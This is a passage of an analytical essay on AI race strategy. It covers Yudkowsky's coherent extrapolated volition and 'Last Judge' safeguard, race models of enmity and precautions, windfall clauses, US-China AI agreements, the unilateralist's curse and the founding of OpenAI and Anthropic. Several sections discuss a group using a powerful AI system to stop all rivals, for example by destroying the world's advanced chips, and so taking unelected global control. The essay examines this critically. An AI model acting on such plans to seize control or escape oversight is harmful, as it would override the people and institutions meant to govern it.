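His safeguard was a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the system off before its final start, but they could not steer it. He would limit them to about three attempts with different versions of the procedure, because every rejection gives them some influence over the result. Choosing one of three outcomes supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Choosing one of sixteen would supply four bits and let them pick an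 outcome that suited them.

A judge can reject a good outcome or approve a bad one. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, many of whom would have been horrified by interracial marriage and might have stopped that future from happening. Refusing a doubtful outcome is easy if it only means another year of work, but a race makes it harder because a less careful builder may finish in that year. Once the system has been started permanently, the judge can no longer intervene.

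#### Choosing the procedure is a choice of values

Somebody would have to decide whose wishes to count in CEV, how far ahead to extrapolate them and how to weigh a passionate minority. Yudkowsky would start with all living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Another group might include chimpanzees from the start, and the two procedures might never reach the same result. He conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

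In Yudkowsky's defence, every available course involves such a choice. Even a group that waits for a vote relies on somebody's decision about who can vote and what share must agree. But a group can choose a starting point that leaves the most room to correct its mistakes. That is why he preferred to begin with humanity's collective wishes rather than grant each person's separately. People acting together could later decide to give everyone separate control, but a system that began with separate control would have no way to change the rules between people. He also recommended following only the advice one would give to a programmer with hostile values.

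This answers people who object to the details, but not those who reject the approach. Someone who believes that right and wrong come from scripture may not care what people would want if they thought faster. Yudkowsky replied that if a scripture is the source of goodness, better-informed people would come to accept it. A believer could doubt that more knowledge and faster thinking lead to faith. CEV would treat that doubt as one more opinion to extrapolate, so using CEV already assumes part of what the believer disputes.

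### Ending the danger first

CEV also requires extremely precise alignment, and the 2004 paper does not explain how to achieve it. A group might therefore build a more limited system first. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, give the example of a system that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without doing anything harmful. This would take extraordinary scientific ability but very little judgement about what makes a good future.

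MIRI's researchers use the term *acute risk period* for the time in which somebody could destroy the world with a powerful AI system. Under their plan, the first group with such a system would end this period by using it for one task that prevents anyone else from causing such a disaster. They illustrated the scale of this task with the example of destroying the world's advanced computer chips, though they said they would not actually do that. People could then take their time answering the larger question of what to do with AI.

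The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord use the term *long reflection* for a period in which humanity works out what kind of future it wants before taking irreversible steps. In Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, this period begins once humanity has made itself safe from extinction and similar disasters. Agreement on values would then come after the first powerful systems but before the most important decisions about how to use them.

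#### What the chance to agree later is worth

The five-year example was based on the assumption that a group building now could not change its aims later. On that assumption, a group that valued a success without agreement at 0.5 would do better to wait unless the rivals' rate was above about 0.42.

Suppose the group has an even chance of obtaining agreement after it builds, which would raise the value of a success to 1. A success is then worth 0.75 on average. With a 0.7 chance of avoiding disaster, building now is worth 0.53 instead of 0.35, and the break-even rate falls from 0.42 to about 0.12. For a group that already valued its own aims at 0.9, the value of building now rises only from 0.63 to 0.67. The prospect of later agreement therefore matters most to groups that are least sure of their values, which also have the most reason to wait.

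Stopping everyone else might add to the danger. If it lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.7 to 0.6, the less confident group's break-even rate rises again, to about 0.20. If nobody ever consults the public, the rate goes back to 0.42 or higher.

#### Who would control the limited system

To prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system, the group would need control over what governments and companies everywhere do with their computers. It would become a kind of world government that nobody had chosen, and it would be strongly tempted to use its system for other purposes. A system able to stop every rival could also do enormous damage if its builders had made a mistake.

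Supporters of the plan reply that a group that went straight to CEV would take just as much control and have less time to find its errors. A limited system at least gives people the option of waiting. Supporters can also point out that nearly everyone wants to prevent the end of the world, so the first task needs much less agreement than choosing a complete set of aims does.

That reply defends the aim better than the choice of enforcer, because a government that shares the aim may still refuse to let a private company enforce it. An international body would be more acceptable as an enforcer, but creating one requires the kind of agreement that the autonomous weapons talks have failed to reach. MIRI has since turned to campaigning for an international halt to developing such systems.

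#### Whether long reflection would settle anything

Gabriel doubted that a long reflection would solve the problem. He was open to the idea that AI might help moral philosophy, but thought it very unlikely that any single current theory contains the whole truth about morality. Even if somebody found such a theory, others could reasonably remain unconvinced. A century of debate might help people understand their disagreements better without reducing the number of them.

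But the reflection would still be useful if it helped people notice a serious moral mistake, as earlier societies eventually did with slavery. It might also lead people to agree on a fair procedure for dividing the future between different ways of life, which would not require a shared theory. This reply is persuasive but incomplete, because people would again have to settle who takes part and how much agreement is enough.

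Postponing everything irreversible also favors some people over others. Someone with a fatal disease that a more powerful system could cure would die because of the delay, and has little reason to value a better answer in a hundred years. A group could reduce this harm by allowing limited uses, such as medical research, while people debate the larger decisions, but it would have to decide which uses are limited enough.

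The plan also relies on the group to give up its power later. It may sincerely intend to consult everyone but keep putting it off, because each year it will find another problem that it thinks only it can handle. It could make its promise more believable by giving outsiders the means to stop the system before it becomes powerful and by setting a fixed date for handing over control. These arrangements require advance agreement only on who can stop the system and when. People might settle that in a few years even if they never agree on what a good future looks like.

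## Rival builders with fundamentally different values

A group that plans to build first and consult everyone later must finish ahead of rivals who may have no such plan. How much it should fear losing depends on how careful those rivals are and what they want their systems to do. A reckless company and a hostile government can both seem like reasons to hurry, but a response that helps against one may be useless or even harmful against the other.

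### Care and values

In the five-year example, the careful group valued a rival's victory at 0.3, on a scale where a disaster is worth 0 and a safe system with agreed aims is worth 1. That value could fit two very different rivals. One is a company that wants exactly what the group wants but tests so little that its system has only a 0.3 chance of avoiding disaster. The other is a foreign government that takes more care and has a 0.6 chance of avoiding disaster, but its values would make a safe system worth only half as much to the group.

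Suppose the group can either give a rival a safety technique that raises the rival's chance of avoiding disaster by 0.2, or negotiate over aims and close half the gap between their values.

| Worth of the rival finishing first | Company with the group's values | Government with different values |
|---|---|---|
| Before the group does anything | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| After help with safety | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
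| After negotiation over aims | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |

Helping with safety does twice as much good at the company as at the government, because the group fully approves of the system that results when the company avoids a disaster. Negotiating with the company over aims achieves nothing. Negotiating with the government does more good than helping it with safety, which could never raise the government's figure above 0.5.

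How long the group should wait also depends on how much a rival's victory is worth. If it is worth nothing, waiting five years is better than building now only if rivals finish at a rate below 0.07 a year, or about a 30% chance that one finishes within the five years. The break-even rate rises to 0.12 if the rival's victory is worth 0.3, and to 0.46 if it is worth 0.6. The last rate is so high because building now has an expected value of only 0.63, so the group loses very little if a rival whose victory is worth 0.6 finishes first.

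A group can therefore choose wrongly by misjudging its rivals. Suppose the rate is 0.2. If a group values a rival's victory at 0 when the true value is 0.6, it will build now for an expected value of 0.63, when waiting would have given 0.71. If it values that victory at 0.6 when the true value is 0, it will wait for an expected value of 0.33, when building would have given 0.63. In this example, too much trust loses more than too much suspicion, but the calculation leaves out how suspicion affects the race.

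### What enmity does to a race

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues also keeps care and values apart, by treating precautions and enmity separately. The earlier figures were for an enmity of 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams and µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster at lower levels:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
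|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

When everyone's capability is public, lower enmity gives the runner-up less reason to overtake the leader. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and takes precautions of 0.6. To pass it, the runner-up would have to cut its own precautions to 0.3, so winning would be worth 0.3. At enmity 0.5, losing is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the runner-up gains nothing by trying. At enmity 1, losing is worth nothing, and the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.3 to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues point out that public information can be safer than private information at low enmity, while private information is safer between bitter rivals when µ is large.

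When teams know only their own capabilities, goodwill reduces risk much less. By the same formula, the chance of disaster is still about 0.33 as enmity approaches 0. A strong team would like to add precautions, but if it does, it will lose to a weaker team that takes fewer. Two groups with almost identical values can therefore still push each other into taking risks. Merging would solve this problem, which is one reason Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects.

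Enmity also depends on more than how far two teams' values differ. Two companies could want the same future for humanity and still have an enmity near 1 if each cares mainly about its own profits and the winner takes them all. So teams can lower enmity by sharing the profits as well as by agreeing on aims.

### When a team would prefer a disaster

Enmity can also be above 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues left this case out, but their formula for teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, still applies. At an enmity of 1.5, it gives a 0.67 chance of disaster, up from 0.50 at an enmity of 1.

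Such enmity makes help with safety look harmful. Suppose the foreign government still has a 0.6 chance of avoiding disaster, but the group now values its success at −0.5. The government's finishing first is then worth −0.3, which lowers the break-even rate for waiting to about 0.05. If the group gives the government a technique that raises its chance of avoiding disaster to 0.8, the value of its finishing first falls to −0.4. By its own values, the group has made things worse, because it has replaced some of the chance of disaster with a greater chance of an outcome it likes even less.

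Karnofsky's advice to share safety techniques widely works best when enmity is below 1. If the group publishes a technique, both the reckless company and the hostile government can use it. With the figures above, publishing makes a win by the company 0.2 better and a win by the government 0.1 worse, so it is still worthwhile if the company is more than half as likely as the government to win. The group can also choose which techniques to share. A technique that makes a failing system switch itself off harmlessly leaves the rival with no system rather than a successful one, so even a group bitterly opposed to the rival has little reason to withhold it.

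A disaster in these models can mean human extinction, so a team should be very sure before it decides that a rival's success would be worse than that. A cruel government may fall or reform, whereas extinction is permanent. If the team values the rival's success at −0.5 when the true figure is 0.5, keeping the technique secret looks like a gain of 0.1 but is a loss of 0.1. Still, it is not absurd to think the rival's success would be worse, because a government with powerful AI might be able to prevent its own fall or reform.

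### Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers

In his paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky wrote that people sometimes asked him what would happen if programmers from al-Qaeda, the militant group behind the September 11 attacks, wrote an AI. He answered that the solar system would end up covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an. His point was that programmers who can't solve alignment won't get what they want, whatever it is. A company that wants to make people smile could similarly end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He worried more about well-meaning researchers with venture capital, who were far more likely to build an AI first.

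Disagreements over values become more important as alignment improves. Suppose a perfect outcome is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. If a builder has a 0.02 chance of avoiding disaster, its victory has an expected value of 0.02 if its values are perfect and 0 if they are worthless. If the chance is 0.9, the same difference in values is worth 0.9. A group that helps to solve alignment therefore also makes it more important who uses the solution.

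Yudkowsky then supposed that the al-Qaeda programmers solve alignment. He thought that people capable of this would have to be unusually cautious, and might worry that their own understanding of Islam was flawed. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building such a system. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They need advice that would correct serious errors in anyone's values, including any in their own. They could best persuade him to take it by pointing out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

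In his account, this reasoning leads both sides to something like CEV. The programmers would tell him to include everyone in the world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims, and he would give them the same advice.

#### Would real opponents accept such a rule?

Even bitter enemies could gain from a neutral rule for deciding whose values an AI system serves. When two teams in the race model have an enmity of 1 and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each has a 0.25 chance of finishing first with a working system. If both took full precautions and tossed a coin to choose between their values, each would have a 0.5 chance of getting what it wants.

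But a side that is well ahead may refuse a coin toss. If it has a 90% chance of finishing first and a 70% chance of then avoiding disaster, it has a 63% chance of doing both by continuing alone. It would accept a rule like CEV only if it thought people were more than 63% likely to adopt its values on reflection. Confidence in its own values could therefore make it more willing to share the decision, as long as it also believed that everyone else would eventually agree.

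A deal of this kind could depend on a disagreement about the facts. The al-Qaeda programmers might accept CEV because they expect humanity to see the truth of Islam, while the American expects something else. If both sides accept it only because neither has seen the outcome, the deal could collapse as soon as one of them looks. Yudkowsky saw this danger. He hoped that the programmers would go on expecting Islam to triumph and not be tempted to interfere, and he would have warned them sternly against checking the result.

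The thought experiment also leaves out most real opponents, including anyone who simply wants to rule the world and anyone who doesn't worry about being wrong. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether even the remaining projects would have something to fight over. He hoped they could agree not to care as long as they were unsure.

A developer can be cautious about technical risks without being cautious about its moral views. American and Soviet engineers both worked hard to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, and this did not make them doubt their governments' aims. A team could be just as careful with alignment and never question its own values. A rival that claimed to be following a neutral rule would still have to prove it, which would be hard if only its own engineers could inspect the system.

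### The argument that authoritarian states must not win

In the public debate about AI, the rival with different values is usually China. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic states, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" in an essay where he described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States.

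The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that Amodei thought autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. Dictators have always needed other people's help, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler whose weapons and informers were machines would depend on far fewer people, so a dictatorship could last much longer than any so far. Elections and independent courts give a democracy more ways to correct its mistakes. If this is right, an authoritarian victory might be worth close to 0, and the careful group should wait only if its rivals are very slow.

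However, democracy may not benefit if a company in a democratic country wins. Voters don't choose the company's aims, and a government could use the company's system to escape the courts. Amodei accepts much of this. In the essay that Axios quotes, he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, partly because they may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He would also rule out defensive uses of AI that make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

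Critics also question whether repression at home implies danger abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei's alarm about China rests on its autocratic government and surveillance state, and that this is partly why he helps the United States. But a government can repress its own people without trying to rule other countries. The reply is that very powerful AI would make foreign domination easier, so a government's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it would do then.

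A country's political system also doesn't show how careful its engineers are. An authoritarian government afraid of losing control might test its systems more thoroughly than a company hurrying to beat its competitors. The values argument would then have to outweigh the difference in care. If an American company had a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and a Chinese company had a 70% chance, someone who valued an American success at 1 would prefer the Chinese company to win if they valued its success above 0.57.

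Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the idea that they must not win. That doesn't make him wrong, and he has also called for slower development. But people in other countries might judge a win by either side quite differently than he does, and engineers on both sides would be deciding for them.

### Fear on both sides

Amodei's plan for slowing down has three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would then coordinate their safety standards and pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says that the steps need not happen strictly in that order, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead.

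According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI.

There is some basis for the charge. A plan that slows everyone while keeping the United States ahead asks China to accept second place, and the same companies support limits on the chips that China can buy. But if only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have time to catch up, which would work against the United States in a cold war. How much time depends on how far behind those developers are, which a later section examines. President Trump rejected the slowdown because it would let China catch up, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

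Both governments can therefore point to the other as a reason to continue, and the race model shows how one side's hostility can affect the other. Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, µ is 1, and both have an enmity of 0.5. Both take full precautions. If one team's enmity now rises to 1, it cuts its precautions to about 0.68. The other team's feelings have not changed, but its rival's victory has become more likely to end in disaster, so winning matters more to it. It cuts its own precautions to about 0.78, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 0.28. (These figures are for the model's equilibrium when the two teams differ in enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate.)

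A values argument for racing can therefore weaken the case for it. With a rival's victory worth 0, the group should build now if rivals finish at a rate above 0.07. But suppose hostility leads the group to cut its precautions, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Building now is then worth 0.45, and the break-even rate rises to about 0.14. This higher rate assumes that a system built after five years of waiting would still be worth 0.9, which requires the hostility to have cooled by then.

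Each side fears the other's victory, and one may have better reason to, since one side's victory may really be much worse than the other's. But fear doesn't prove that, because each side would feel it anyway. A group that relies on the argument should be able to name something a rival could do to lower its estimate of the danger, because otherwise the rival has no reason to try.

### Giving the loser a share

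Enemies can reduce what they stand to lose without agreeing on values. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, warned that treating a competition as a total war can turn it into one. He thought it mattered how much those who fall behind share in the leaders' gains, for instance through trade.

Shared ownership can reduce enmity between rivals. If each of two companies owns a third of the other and only the winner earns anything, the winner gets two thirds of the prize and the loser gets one third. The loser gets half as much as the winner instead of nothing, which in effect lowers an enmity of 1 to 0.5. In the race model with no information and µ at 1, that is enough for both to take full precautions.

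*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a similar idea to the race model. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The effect of this promise depends on the share that the winner donates and on how much the companies like the causes.

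Suppose two companies have an enmity of 1, and the winner must donate half the prize. Both companies consider a donation 80% as good as keeping the money. The winner gets 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.4 from the half it donates, or 0.9 in all. The loser gets 0.4, because it also values the donation. The loser is therefore 0.5 worse off than the winner, and dividing that by the winner's 0.9 gives an effective enmity of 0.56.

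With no information and µ at 1, precautions rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance of disaster falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Each company's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.25 to about 0.59, even though the winner gives away half its prize. If the companies thought the donation was as bad as a disaster, the clause would not help, so they would need to find causes they both like.

Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from joining an agreement when the race is most dangerous, and that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. To get everyone to join, the researchers suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor has signed. A single refusal would then release all the others, as it would with a promise to slow down if everyone else does.

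A winner might also break the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall this large might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Companies could instead hand over part of their shares to an independent body before anyone wins, which would be harder to reverse than a promise to pay later.

Sharing profits is more likely to work between companies than between governments with different values. In theory, the same clause lowers an enmity of 1.5 to 0.83, so that a team no longer prefers a disaster to its rival's success, but this assumes the winner can divide the whole prize. A government can give away half its income from AI and keep all its surveillance and weapons, and people who fear those won't feel much safer. To reassure them, it would have to share control over what the system does.

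### Safety agreements between enemies

Governments can also agree on particular dangers while they go on competing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following year, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American planes had taken off near Soviet ships to help an American ship that Israel had attacked.

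The hotline helped both sides because neither wanted a nuclear war that began with a misunderstanding, and it did not require either to trust the other's aims. It did nothing to slow the arms race, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years. A hotline is easier to agree on than a limit on weapons because it doesn't change the balance of power and neither side has much to gain by cheating.

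The United States and China agreed on something similar for AI in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it to the nuclear hotline and quotes nearly identical statements in which the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two weeks after the charge of Cold War tactics, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role, so the two countries still differ over who should set the rules.

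For the US-China incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, the analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. That distinction will be hard to apply in a crisis, because a government that has launched an attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

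Other parts of the dialogue go further than the hotline did. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would be giving safety techniques to a rival, which makes sense only if each would rather see the other succeed than see a disaster. Both may also benefit indirectly, since a shared way of testing would make later promises easier to check.

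In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's view that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement. But the agreement will be hard to verify. An officer who approves every target an AI system suggests is technically taking part in the decision, and an outside observer could not tell how much thought went into each approval.

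The rivalry still continued. That week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both leaders had promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

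## Whether a careful group can trust its own judgement

A group that builds early because it distrusts its rivals has to trust its own judgement. Premise 4 requires its system to be safe enough and better than theirs, and the group usually judges both. Money and vanity can distort its judgement, but even an honest and selfless group is likely to err towards building if it is one of several that could act.

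### One optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good. The step happens if the most optimistic of them favours it, and that person has often underestimated the danger. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the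 winner may have paid too much by every other bidder's estimate.

Suppose that building a powerful AI system now would be worth −1 to the world. Each group's estimate equals this value plus an independent random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group builds if its estimate is positive, which requires an error above 1 and happens 16% of the time. If five groups could build, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one builds 58% of the time. With ten groups, at least one builds 82% of the time. This happens even though no group is selfish and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

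The groups can reduce the problem without talking to each other by requiring a higher estimate before they build. A group that finds itself alone in wanting to build should conclude that its estimate is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold each group should use if such projects are worth zero on average and their true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates. Each group should build only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four.

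With that higher bar, the chance that at least one of four groups builds a system worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. If the system is worth +1, the chance that somebody builds it is still 94%, because only one group has to clear the bar. But this works only if all four raise it, because a careful group that becomes more cautious on its own doesn't make the other three less optimistic.

### Waiting for everyone has the opposite fault

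A group that waits for unanimous agreement gives every other party the power to block it. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

Suppose the true value of building is +1. Each of the five groups wrongly opposes it 16% of the time, so a rule requiring all five to agree blocks it 58% of the time. With twenty groups, the rule blocks it 97% of the time. A majority vote among five groups approves it 97% of the time, and approves a system worth −1 only 3% of the time.

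These figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The last two columns of this table assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two groups' errors.

| How many of five groups must favour building | Built if truly −1, separate errors | Built if truly +1, separate errors | Built if truly −1, correlated errors | Built if truly +1, correlated errors |
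|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 58% | almost 100% | 41% | 99% |
| Three | 3% | 97% | 11% | 89% |
| Four | 0.3% | 82% | 5% | 79% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% | 1% | 59% |

When the groups' errors are correlated, a single group is less likely to judge very differently from the rest, so acting alone is less dangerous and requiring unanimity is less of an obstacle. But voting also protects the groups less, because a group that checks its view against the others' is comparing it with views that partly share its errors, and if all their errors were identical, five groups would judge no better than one.

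Voting helps even less against a bias that everyone shares. If all five groups overrate building by 1, each has an even chance of favouring a system whose true value is −1. At least one group then builds it 97% of the time if each decides alone, and a majority approves it half the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) mentions optimism bias as a separate danger from the curse, and AI companies with investors to please seem likely to suffer from both.

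Based on the table, a careful group has little reason to wait for full consensus, even if its only aim is to guard against its own errors. Requiring four votes instead of three may be worthwhile when a mistake would be permanent. If the groups err independently, the extra vote cuts wrong approvals from 3% to 0.3% but raises wrong refusals from 3% to 18%. The groups can vote again after a wrong refusal, as long as nobody outside the vote has built a system in the meantime.

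#### Who gets a vote

The vote also has to include people who never became able to build because they opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to act only because they thought the idea was bad and never developed the means. Suppose twenty teams consider starting an AI company when building is truly worth −1. On average, about three will judge it favourably and go ahead. If only those three companies later vote on whether to build, they will vote three to nil in favour, whereas all twenty teams would have voted 17 to three against.

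A participant might also vote without meaning to obey the result. In one of their examples, four of five countries agree to be bound by a vote on cooling the planet, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. Excluding the fifth country from the vote seems fairer and gives it some reason to cooperate, but does not stop it from going ahead. If the fifth country is a less careful builder, premise 2 applies to the other four again.

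People have sometimes managed a pause of this kind. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They settled only how to do the research safely, which is much less than agreeing on values.

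### Two objections to the curse

In the model, a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, and holding back is worth zero. People who argue against waiting reject both assumptions. If a rival is certain to build, holding back leaves the world with the rival's system, so the group might be right to build a system it wishes nobody would build.

That reasoning still relies on the group's judgement, because the group has to estimate how dangerous its rivals are and how much better it would do. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated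 the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Groups are also likely to misjudge how they compare with each other. Suppose five groups are equally careful, and each is as likely to overestimate its own carefulness relative to the others as to underestimate it. There is then a 97% chance that at least one believes it is more careful than the rest. The existence of a group that believes this is therefore very weak evidence that any group really is more careful.

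The other objection is that many people we now admire acted alone against the judgement of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede it is not at all clear that more conformity would have improved history.

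In reply, "The Unilateralist's Curse" argues that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures, and that scholars in past centuries were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone partly corrected for it. The 2013 version adds that the successes may not be independent. Centuries of discoveries could amount to one lucky bet on science, which would be weaker evidence about the next case than a long run of separate successes. These replies are reasonable but hard to test. For AI, it matters more that people could survive the historical mistakes and often correct them. The historical record could not include a disaster that nobody survived.

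### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December. The message, collected in *OpenAI email archives*, became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

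In a few lines, Altman had assumed premise 2 and part of premise 4. A month later, he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement", but he gave no evidence that a new laboratory would be safer than Google's. Musk was more worried about DeepMind, Google's AI company. He wrote in February 2016 that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

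In the same month, he told his co-founders that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is good advice for a business that wants to keep up, but it biases a group's decision about whether to join a dangerous race, because overestimating a rival, as Rotblat also did, makes joining look more necessary.

The founders had set out together because they expected to handle AI better than Google would, but they also came to doubt each other. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that because he feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement.

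The founders of a careful group can't be sure who will control it when its system is ready, or what pressures those people will face. OpenAI says that starting as a nonprofit felt right in 2015, but that it later realised it would have to change its structure to attract enough capital. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the original purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore did not settle whether he was right.

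Anthropic began with a similar judgement about OpenAI. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) writes that seven former OpenAI leaders founded the company, including Dario Amodei, who left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the dangers seriously enough. Frazier quotes Anthropic describing its strategy as a "calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

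OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI, and Musk later started another competitor, xAI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders may both have been right. But people would have founded such companies even if the differences in how careful the developers were had been small or imaginary, so outsiders need better evidence than the founders' confidence.

### Adding a racer or changing the race

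Another difficulty with the premise "if powerful AI is coming regardless" is that each company that acts on it helps to bring powerful AI about. One reader commenting on the OpenAI emails wrote that OpenAI's founding dramatically heated up a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. Another thought that the founders had made things much worse by joining the race in order to steer it.

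The emails contain some support for this charge. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman wrote that he had heard DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each. OpenAI was competing for researchers and money, but the emails don't show how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of that competition. Google was already investing heavily, and another competitor might have appeared if OpenAI had not.

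In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever, another founder, accepted that openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, and answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. That was a sensible change of plan, but it relied on the founders to recognise when they were close.

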